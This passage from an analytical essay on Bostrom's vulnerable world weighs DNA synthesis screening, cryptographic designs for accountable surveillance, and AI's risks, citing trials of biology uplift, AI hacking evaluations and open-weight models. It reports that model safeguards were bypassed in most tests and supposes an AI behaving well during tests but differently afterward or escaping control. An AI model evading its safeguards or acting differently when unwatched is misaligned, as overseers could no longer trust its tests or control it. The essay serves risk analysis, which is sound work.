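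National rules can have some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. This gives only suppliers who want American customers a reason to comply.

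The model also depends on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen. If they can identify one that doesn't, the figure in the last column becomes 100% for any coverage below 100%. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of companies that screen. But under the new American policy, the health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, which researchers need in order to obey the rules, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A company missing from the list may still screen, so some uncertainty remains, but a law that covered every supplier would avoid the problem.

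IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. The analogy has two weaknesses. If 2% of cars have LoJack, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, whereas someone buying DNA for an attack might need very few orders. Car thieves also have ordinary motives, whereas Bostrom's worst attackers don't fear punishment. But these attackers want to succeed, so the prospect of being reported before they are ready might still discourage them.

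Whether a 44% failure rate is acceptable depends on how many people try to obtain the DNA. If 8,000 people wanted to release a pathogen that kills billions and had the skill to make it, about 3,500 would obtain the DNA, and screening would be practically useless. But if only one such person appeared every ten years on average, screening would cut the annual chance that at least one obtains the DNA from 9.5% to 4.3%, which is a large improvement. Most who got the DNA would probably still fail to make a weapon.

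### How long will the bottleneck last?

When scientists first synthesized the poliovirus genome in 2002, it cost $300,000. IFP puts the price of the same material today at under $1,000, so the cost has halved about every three years. Cheaper DNA helps medicine, but it also makes screening each customer a larger share of the price, which gives suppliers that screen carelessly a bigger advantage.

Benchtop machines are the greater threat to the bottleneck, because they could spread DNA synthesis from 200 companies to many thousands of laboratories. Few are in use so far, but IFP expects them to become more common and to make longer sequences. Suppose that 1% of the world's DNA synthesis is done on unscreened machines and that this share doubles every three years (both figures are invented). The share would stay below 10% for almost ten years and reach half after about 17. A government that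 waited until the problem was obvious, say at 10%, would have about seven years before the share reached half.

Locks on new machines could extend this period considerably, since unlocked ones would gradually wear out. That requires manufacturers' home countries to adopt similar rules. Adding locks during design is also much easier than retrofitting thousands of machines later, but IFP says that nobody works full-time on securing the machines.

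A temporary bottleneck is enough if it lasts until better defenses are ready. IFP presents screening as a way to gain time for vaccines, protective equipment and other countermeasures while AI makes biological expertise easier to obtain. But defenses can be slow to reach people. Even in the Covid vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Gronvall would like more money to go to vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would still be useful once the bottleneck was gone.

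### Most of the safety, or only some of it?

Supporters think such controls provide a great deal of protection with very little expense or intrusion. RAND Europe estimates that mandatory screening in the European Union would bring net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year, compared with €1.1 billion if only EU-funded researchers had to buy from suppliers that screen, and €193 million under voluntary guidance. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) estimates that every pound spent on screening in Britain would bring about £3.50 in security benefits.

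These figures depend on guesses about how often rare disasters happen, so they cannot show how much screening improves safety. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for mandatory screening, also helped fund RAND Europe's study. But the ranking of the three policies is more believable than the figures themselves, because it follows from the same arithmetic as the table above.

Support for mandatory DNA synthesis screening is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories of an open letter, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make DNA. Established companies may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and Hopkins names regulatory capture as a risk. Free screening software reduces the burden on smaller companies.

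The strongest argument for starting with these controls is that they would be of little use to a tyrant. A ruler who inherited a database of DNA orders could use it to harass biologists, but not to find dissidents or track future leaders. The controls would also weaken the case for watching everyone. In the rough example that weighed tyranny against devastation, worldwide surveillance was worth its risk only if the tyranny would last less than about 64 years. If biological controls first removed a quarter of the danger, surveillance would have less left to prevent, and the limit would fall to 48 years.

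Bostrom would not object to these measures, but he warns that they cover only "special subsets of scenarios" and may be temporary. They would do nothing about a bomb made of metal and glass, or about two governments each tempted to strike first. Even within biology, most screening software looks for sequences that resemble ones already known to be dangerous. Developers are working on software to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. If they succeed, screening could catch some unforeseen biological black balls, as long as the attacker still had to order the DNA.

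## Designs for monitoring that answers to the public

Where controls on one field are not enough, broader monitoring would be much less frightening if its designers could rule out turnkey totalitarianism, in which a later ruler uses a well-meant system for repression. Bostrom thinks there "might be no fundamental barrier" to a system that works and is somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. He adds in a note that someone could subvert the project during construction, or that flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation. He also notes that even if the system worked perfectly, it could inspire other governments to build copies without its democratic safeguards.

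### Finding one thing and nothing else

Bostrom suggests structured transparency, in which each party learns only what it legitimately needs and the system runs only if several independent parties give permission. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, explain why this is hard to do by ordinary means. Anyone who receives a copy of information can usually do what they like with it. Useful information also tends to come bundled with other information. For example, a video that places a suspect at the scene also shows everyone else who was there. And an overseer who is supposed to prevent misuse has to see everything, so the overseer could misuse it too.

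They divide the problem into five parts and illustrate each with a letter.

| Part | What it guarantees | In a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it. | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out more than the sender meant to reveal. | Leaving sensitive details out |
| Input verification | The information comes from a source the recipient trusts. | The signature |
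| Output verification | Nobody tampered with the processing. | A wax seal |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change how the information is used without the agreed authority. | Shipping it in a safe with a combination lock |

A bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is inside. Ben Garfinkel argues that AI could do the same for data. If software examines the records and reports only whether it found anything forbidden, no official needs to read the rest. But somebody could still read the records later if they are stored in readable form, so ideally the software would work on data that nobody can read.

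Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. In secure multiparty computation, several organizations each process scrambled pieces of the data. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) lists both among the tools for input privacy, many of which can in theory carry out any computation.

A small sum shows how multiparty computation works. Suppose three offices have to add a 7 and a 5 without learning either number. The owner of the 7 picks two random numbers below 100, say 52 and 91, then chooses a third, 64, so that the three total 207, which ends in 07. Each office receives one of the three. The owner of the 5 does the same with 18, 33 and 54, which total 105. Each office then adds its two numbers, which gives 70, 124 and 118. These total 312, and the last two digits are the answer, 12. Even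 if two offices pool their numbers, they learn nothing about the 7 or the 5 beyond what they can infer from the answer, because the third office's numbers could be anything.

Estonian researchers have used this technique on real government records to find out whether students who had jobs were less likely to graduate, without the education ministry or the tax authority revealing its records to anyone. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum have proposed a version for the police. To find a phone that was near several bank robberies, investigators would normally collect the call records of everyone in the area of each robbery. With multiparty computation, they would learn only which numbers appear in the records from every robbery.

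Searching everyone's video this way is far from practical. Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption takes heavy computation even for relatively simple tasks, while multiparty computation requires the participants to exchange far more messages. Suppose that computing accounts for a tenth of the High-tech Panopticon's $140 per person per year, and that hiding the footage multiplies the computing cost by a thousand (the tenth and the thousand are invented figures). Computing would then cost about $115 trillion a year, nearly all of world output. Having each tag analyze its own footage and send only alarms would be cheaper, but wearers could tamper with the analysis, and whoever supplied the software updates would control what the tags looked for.

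That last problem would remain even if the computing were free. An encrypted search for bombs can become a search for banned books, just as trainers can teach a dog to find banknotes instead of explosives. Trask and colleagues accept this and call their tools "morally agnostic".

### A panel of strangers

In Bostrom's design, the authorities would receive the full version of an anonymized clip only if at least ten people on a panel of 100 random citizens voted to investigate. An official with a grudge couldn't decide alone whom to investigate, and a government couldn't identify the people in the clips without some support from the public.

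But ten votes out of 100 is a low threshold. Suppose the AI flags a harmless meeting of an unpopular religious group. If 5% of citizens would vote to investigate it, the panel forwards the clip only 3% of the time. The chance rises to 55% if 10% would, and to 94% if 15% would. An intolerant minority could therefore use the panel to expose people whom most citizens would leave alone. Requiring 50 votes would prevent this, but then a real plot that only one citizen in five could recognize would have practically no chance of reaching the police.

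Anonymizing footage also protects people less than it seems to. A voice or the view from a window may identify someone whose face is blurred, and Trask and colleagues point out that anyone with enough other information can sometimes reverse anonymization. Reviewing footage of somebody making a weapon would also teach 100 strangers how to make one. If panels of 100 reviewed 8,000 real plots, 800,000 people would see one. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there is a 55% chance that at least one of those viewers would.

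The panel also depends on whoever controls the AI, since citizens vote only on the clips the AI selects. A government that wanted to protect an ally could keep the ally's clips from reaching a panel.

### Letting everyone watch

The science fiction writer David Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, proposes preventing abuse by revealing more information rather than less. In a 1997 book he argued that if officials can watch citizens, citizens should be able to watch officials and each other. He compares this to a restaurant, where diners could easily eavesdrop on the next table but seldom do, because others would notice and think badly of them. If paper screens separated the tables, an eavesdropper could press an ear to the paper without anyone seeing.

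The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that mutual disclosure does not equalize people who start with unequal power. A police officer who reads someone's identity card can search databases, create a police record or add the person to a watch list. Reading the officer's card gives a citizen no comparable power. Schneier compares existing power to an exponent. To use invented figures, if a citizen with an exponent of 1 and an official with an exponent of 2 each learn ten facts about the other, the citizen gains 10 units of power and the official gains 100.

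Brin replies that secrecy lets the powerful exploit this difference even more. Free societies have coped by setting powerful groups against each other, such as regulators against business leaders, and by letting ordinary people pool their influence in campaigning organizations. He also asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to be watched. He thinks the powerful would probably write the definition and then exploit every exception.

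The two agree that citizens should be able to record the police. Schneier describes the case of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. The recording helped Crespo because a court would listen to it, and in a country whose judges obeyed the police, it might only have brought him more trouble.

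For monitoring meant to prevent catastrophe, a reasonable answer to Brin's question about who counts as powerful is anyone who operates the monitoring system. The rule could apply to that job instead of a class of people, so that whoever does the job has to work in public view. Brin's proposal for ordinary citizens suits this purpose much less well, because if everyone could watch everyone else's laboratory, the first person to discover an easily made weapon would reveal to everyone how to make it.

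### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance" and uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where mathematics applies and strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

Nielsen is surprised by how little harm some existing surveillance seems to have done. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet serious abuses appear to be rare. This is weak evidence about a government system because, as Nielsen acknowledges, Apple has no power of life and death over him, and its customers can switch to another company.

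Nielsen's other reason for hope, that many obvious improvements to surveillance remain untried, is more persuasive. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they have rarely divided the work among groups with different motives, because their designers put the regime first. Competition may be difficult to arrange, though, since Nielsen describes surveillance as more naturally a monopoly than computing is. Having auditors compete instead of police might be a substitute. He leaves the design to future work.

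### One search from start to finish

Suppose that a weapon needs one unusual part, which has no other use and which anyone with a 3D printer can make. The government wants to block printing of the part without learning what else people print.

1. The legislature passes a law that names the part. The law expires after two years.
2. Outside experts test the search program. The operators then publish its "fingerprint", a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program.
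3. Before printing anything, a printer splits the design into five scrambled pieces and its owner's identity into five more. It sends one piece of each to five keyholders: a court, the privacy regulator, the company that runs the network, a body appointed by the opposition parties, and a university.
4. The keyholders' computers jointly search the design for the part. The only result is a yes or no and a job number. If the answer is no, the printer starts and the keyholders delete their pieces.
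5. If the answer is yes, the printer refuses the job and the police apply for a warrant. If a judge grants it and at least four keyholders agree, they combine their pieces of the owner's identity.
6. Every new program, warrant and unmasking goes into a public log. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone with an earlier copy can tell if someone has rewritten the log.
7. Auditors from outside the government submit test designs, some containing the part, and compare the log with the keyholders' own records.

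With 100 million print jobs a year and one false alarm per 100,000 jobs, the judge would see about 1,000 innocent cases a year, or four each working day, which is few enough to review carefully.

Requiring more keyholders to agree makes abuse harder, but it also makes the system less reliable in real cases. The table assumes that each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing or failing to respond when the police have a real plotter.

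| Keyholders who must agree | Enough are corrupt to unmask anyone | They block a real case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

None of these rules would be reliable enough if stopping the weapon depended on the keyholders' consent. With 8,000 plotters who could each end civilization, the system could miss at most about one in 800,000. The example avoids this problem because the printer rejects the job automatically, and the keyholders decide only whether the police learn who sent it. The Panopticon can't so easily separate stopping a weapon from identifying its maker, because the police have to find someone who is building a weapon by hand before they can stop them.

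The search would still miss anyone who used an old printer without the lock or disguised the design well enough to fool the program. If the keyholders kept refusing to unmask a real plotter, that person could go on trying.

### What cryptography can guarantee

If the encryption is sound and the software has no serious errors, cryptography can guarantee that three keyholders working together learn nothing about who sent a job. It can let outsiders check that the program that ran matches the fingerprint the operators published. It can also expose any later change to the log.

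This design can't guarantee that the keyholders are independent. If one ruler chooses all five, the chance that they are all corrupt may be close to 10%, whichever rule applies. And if four keyholders agree to unmask somebody, they can combine their pieces of the key on a private computer and leave no trace in the log.

Encryption can also weaken with time. Most practical homomorphic encryption relies on a problem called Ring-LWE, which involves lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some versions of this problem much faster than experts had expected. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that people can no longer consider Ring-LWE hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical.

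The immediate danger is very small. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to succeed against the weakest versions of two American encryption standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only when a quantity called the degree is extremely large, whereas the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024.

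These assessments concentrate on the standards, so the effect on homomorphic encryption has to be inferred, and it seems less reassuring. Common homomorphic schemes use the same kind of mathematical structure with degrees from about 8,000 to 65,000. If an attack takes 2^*n* steps for degree *n*, doubling the degree doubles the exponent. If it takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, doubling the degree from 32,768 to 65,536 raises the total only from 2^225 to 2^256. A larger degree would then add much less security than designers had assumed, although these figures illustrate the rate of growth and do not estimate how many steps a real attack would take.

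The attack also requires much more computation as another quantity, the rank, increases. Aaronson notes in an update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve this part of the algorithm. Many homomorphic schemes have a rank of one, the lowest possible, so they get the least protection from rank.

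Nobody has a practical attack on homomorphic encryption. But a government that stored everyone's encrypted records could wait for better algorithms and larger quantum computers, and then read the records without asking any keyholder. Deleting records promptly would protect against this. Designers could also base the encryption on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. CIRG regards Anthropic's other findings as evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

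The printer search would be largely unaffected, because it uses the same kind of multiparty computation as the sum above. The pieces are random numbers, so too few of them would reveal nothing, even to a computer with unlimited power. But an eavesdropper who recorded all five pieces on their way to the keyholders could put them together if the encryption on those connections later failed. The weakness in BN254, which Ethereum's developers had to deal with in December 2026, is a more immediate concern, because many methods of proving that a computer ran the right program rely on BN254.

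CIRG recommends building systems so that engineers can quickly replace an encryption scheme that fails. This is sensible, but anyone authorized to replace a monitoring system's encryption quickly could also weaken it.

### What only institutions can prevent

A corrupt police officer could not browse people's designs in the printer system, but could hack into an opponent's printer, submit the forbidden part from it and then apply for a warrant with evidence that looked genuine. An officer could also lie to the judge or ignore an alarm about a friend. Auditors would have a good chance of noticing ignored alarms, but the lie would succeed unless somebody questioned it.

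The closest real example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which the United States created in 1978 to approve spying inside the country. It meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. By the end of 2012 it had approved more than 33,000 applications and refused 11. Those figures understate the court's scrutiny, since officials often revise an application when a judge raises concerns. The presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period had changed substantially.

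But judges can't correct errors they don't know about. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four FBI applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former campaign adviser to Donald Trump, all of which the court had approved. An FBI lawyer who had altered an email about Page later pleaded guilty. In the printer system, an independent advocate could argue the suspect's side before any unmasking, without knowing the suspect's name.

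A captured legislature could change the system without breaking any rules. It could add banned books to the list of forbidden designs, reduce the number of keyholders needed to unmask someone from four to two, appoint its own supporters as keyholders and extend the expiry date. The cryptography would then enforce the new rules just as it had enforced the old ones. Some of these changes would appear in the log, but the log could not reverse them.

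Outside auditors are vulnerable in the same way. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did valuable work when it examined the bulk collection of phone records and found little benefit. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. An auditor would be harder to disable if several parties appointed its members and no single leader could dismiss them.

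Expiry dates have a mixed record. They forced Congress to decide in 2010 and 2011 whether to renew the law behind the phone records program, but voters could not judge those decisions because they did not know how the government was using the law. Congress renewed it both times. Voters knew about the program by the next deadline, in 2015, because Edward Snowden had disclosed it two years earlier, and Congress replaced it with a narrower one.

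A secret change to the search target may be the hardest abuse to detect, and the phone records program provides an example. The court allowed the National Security Agency to search the records only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that, for more than two years, the agency had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. A public log of changes to the list, with the numbers hidden, might have prompted questions much sooner.

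The other change would not have shown up in a software log. The law let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation. In 2006 the court secretly accepted that "relevant" could cover practically everyone's phone records, and the public did not find out until 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorized the program. In the printer example, officials could likewise decide in secret that the forbidden "part" included anything that might help someone make the part. If the experts who approved the new program had to keep its purpose secret, the public would see a new fingerprint in the log but would not know what it meant.

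Publishing exactly what the system looks for is a workable remedy when the target is a part that everyone already knows is dangerous. But a system meant to catch an unforeseen weapon would have to flag things that aren't on any published list. If its operators did learn what the weapon was, publishing a precise description might tell people how to build it. The printer search is accountable largely because it is narrow, so it can't simply be scaled up into the general system that Bostrom's argument requires.

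## What kind of vulnerability AI creates

AI has many uses and can fit all four of Bostrom's types of vulnerability at once, unlike the forbidden printer part, which had one use and one danger. A remedy that works for one type may do nothing about the others.

| Type | How AI could open it | What might help | What would do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Models give destructive skills to very many people. | Safeguards on models, controls on materials, better defenses | Slowing the leading developers, once dangerous models are public |
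| Type-2a | Developers or states launch unsafe systems because they fear a rival will do so first. | Agreements that each side can check | Watching private citizens |
| Type-2b | Many companies and users each add a slight harm. | Taxes, liability, shared standards | Catching a few extreme offenders |
| Type-0 | Careful developers misjudge a system, and it escapes their control. | Better tests, and time to run them | Punishing malicious users |

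### Races, small harms and honest mistakes

Bostrom mentions the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in a footnote, as a possible real-world case of Type-2a. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Suppose that launching now carries a chance *a* of catastrophe, that waiting would make the leader's own system safe, and that a rival would then launch first with probability *q* and cause a catastrophe with probability *b*. Launching now is the less dangerous choice whenever

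*a* < *q* × *b*.

Suppose the leader's launch has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (*a*) and the rival's has a 30% chance (*b*). Even a leader that cares only about preventing catastrophe should then launch once it thinks the rival is more than one third likely to go first. Two developers can't both be right that the other is three times as reckless, but if both believe it, both will hurry.

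Bostrom describes another Type-2a danger, in which rulers kill much of their own population. Today this would usually spark revolts and wreck the economy that supports the ruler. A centralized AI police force could suppress the revolts, and robots could replace the workers. He adds that the same technology would probably weaken the motive, since such a ruler would already be secure and rich. Even so, the High-tech Panopticon would contribute to this danger.

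The Type-2b case is weaker. Nielsen lists misinformation and racial bias among the harms that AI companies impose on everyone else, but these fall far below Bostrom's threshold. A more worrying candidate is the way developers decide whether a new model is safe to release. Before launching its model Beam, Reflection tested in a small trial whether it helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the results were not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one pathogen.

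Comparing a new model with what people can already get is reasonable for a single release, but it can miss an increase that builds up over many. If each new model helped an attacker 10% more than the last (an invented figure), twenty releases would multiply the help almost sevenfold. A small trial could easily miss a 10% difference, so twenty companies could each honestly report that they had found no significant increase.

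An AI accident is Type-0 only if the developers would have gone ahead even without rivals. Many AI accidents would not meet this condition. Researchers have warned publicly for years that an AI might pursue goals its designers did not intend, so the risk is hardly hidden, and a company that launches anyway because it fears a competitor belongs under Type-2a. In a pure Type-0 accident, the developers would have cooperated and tested the system as much as they thought necessary, but still been wrong about its safety. This is quite possible, partly because an AI might behave well during tests and differently afterward. The scientists who miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo did not face this problem, since lithium behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

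### How much models help with biology

Most of the Type-1 evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They greatly improve novices' performance on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of such problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices probably made the results worse. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

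The results for laboratory work were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had internet access. The other also had leading LLMs, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

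The models may still have helped. The LLM group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task. But so few people finished that the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, and the true effect could have been a slight harm or quite a large benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

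The obvious explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice was also to blame. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them succeeded, which is 21%. But many had ordered extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. (It may overstate what everyone else could have done, because people who chose well may also have been better with their hands.)

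This makes the trial much less reassuring, since bad advice is easier to fix than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites work showing that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. However, that work did not test whether a terrorist could buy the DNA, and an experiment can still fail when the instructions are accurate.

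Five people without AI also completed the core tasks, so inexperience was not a complete barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. But the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention, so screening DNA orders would still matter even if every chatbot gave perfect advice.

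People with some training may be a bigger concern than novices. The same review suggests that they could benefit more because they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biological research done with its Claude models. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists.

The number of capable people could easily matter more than how much AI helps each one. Suppose 180,000 specialists could attempt an attack, each has a one in ten million chance of being willing in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The annual chance of a successful attack is then about 0.2%. If AI raised the number of capable people to ten million and multiplied the success rate by 1.4, the trial's estimate, the chance would be 13%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the larger number of people. Trials so far have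 measured how much AI helps a volunteer, but nobody has a good estimate of how many people it would make capable.

### Breaking into computers

The evidence on hacking is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. In April 2026, two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI has observed.

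AISI's simulated networks favor the attacker. They contain vulnerabilities, and they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The missing defenders may matter most, because without them a model doesn't need to evade detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI for security risks, reports that this OpenAI model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

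Defenders have these tools too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a model of similar ability.

But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A user who merely opened a malicious web page could have lost saved passwords. Finding flaws before attackers do therefore helps defenders only if they can also install the fixes before attackers exploit them.

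None of this comes close to Bostrom's threshold of over a billion deaths or world output halved for a decade. It is hard to see how hackers would kill that many people, and to keep output that low they would have to keep breaking systems faster than people could repair them. The hacking results are very good evidence that AI can give many people destructive skills, but much weaker evidence of a Type-1 vulnerability. A pathogen that needs only one successful release is a better candidate, but the evidence that AI helps with pathogens is less certain.

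### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. If a company keeps the weights on its own computers, it can monitor and ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone can download a copy and run it in private, and the company permanently loses these options. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

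Zhipu AI released its GLM-5.3 model openly in August 2026 with safeguards that were easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They published these results for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but AISI likewise found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models.

Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, which gives defenders that long to prepare. The newest estimate of the lag in hacking, from October 2026, is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which published Barry's estimate, found that the lag in overall ability averaged four months between January and May 2026.

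These figures depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The lag also varies by model. A preliminary assessment by AISI and the US government's center for testing AI, CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models.

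If the October estimate holds, open models will be as good at hacking as today's best closed ones by about the middle of 2027. Half a year may be enough time for a software company to find and fix its worst flaws, but it is far too short to install air filters in the world's buildings or stock its clinics with vaccines. The safeguards on open models may be weaker in biology as well, since CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

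Open release changes AI from a technology that is hard to obtain, like uranium, into one that is easy to obtain, like glass. Leading models need huge data centers, so only a few companies make them, and governments can see where. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warns that this may not last even if nobody publishes weights. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, or by half every six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best ones within a year. Kembery concludes that such developments could lead to a vulnerable world, though he admits that progress on small models might stall.

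There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Hospitals and companies can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, and safety researchers can study its internals. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes its chief, Clem Delangue, who says that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, because most hospitals have far less expertise than a technology company like Hugging Face.

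### Is AI a black ball?

People have had powerful AI for several years without civilization collapsing, so the claim that AI is a black ball must be about future systems, or about today's systems once they have spread further. One version of the claim is that superintelligence would escape human control. Another is that AI is dangerous because of what it helps people discover. In that case, AI would be a faster way of drawing balls from Bostrom's urn, and its danger would depend on which balls the urn contains.

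Nielsen thinks disputes about superintelligence often come down to whether the world is friendly or vulnerable. If there is no easy way to destroy civilization, an AI that answers every question can't reveal one. If there are many, even a perfectly obedient AI is dangerous, because it will obey whoever asks. Two people can therefore agree on how capable AI will become and still disagree completely about the risk. An AI with goals of its own might be dangerous even in a friendly world, since it might not need an easy method.

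Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organizations had to learn how to use them. On this view, a model's test scores are a poor guide to its effects, and institutions have time to adapt. The laboratory trial fits this view well, because models that did very well on written tests barely helped people with laboratory work. The limited release of Mythos Preview also fits, because it gave defenders time to prepare.

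The argument is weak here because it is mainly organizations that adopt technology slowly. A hospital needs approval, training and a budget before it changes how it works, but a lone attacker doesn't. "Normal technology" could therefore accurately describe AI in the economy and still not apply to the one user in a million who matters for Type-1. The argument is more convincing for hacking, where society can absorb many successful attacks, than for pathogens, where society might not survive a single attack.

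AI could also close vulnerabilities that other technologies open, by finding software flaws, speeding up vaccines or checking that states obey a treaty. It makes the world safer only if these benefits outweigh the danger it adds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that other technologies devastate civilization, and AI removes a third of that risk. The total risk rises to about 11% if AI has a 5% chance of causing devastation itself, and falls to 9.5% if that chance is 3%. The break-even point is about 3.6%, so people who agree that AI would help greatly against pandemics can still disagree about whether it makes the world safer overall.

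### Evidence that could separate these views

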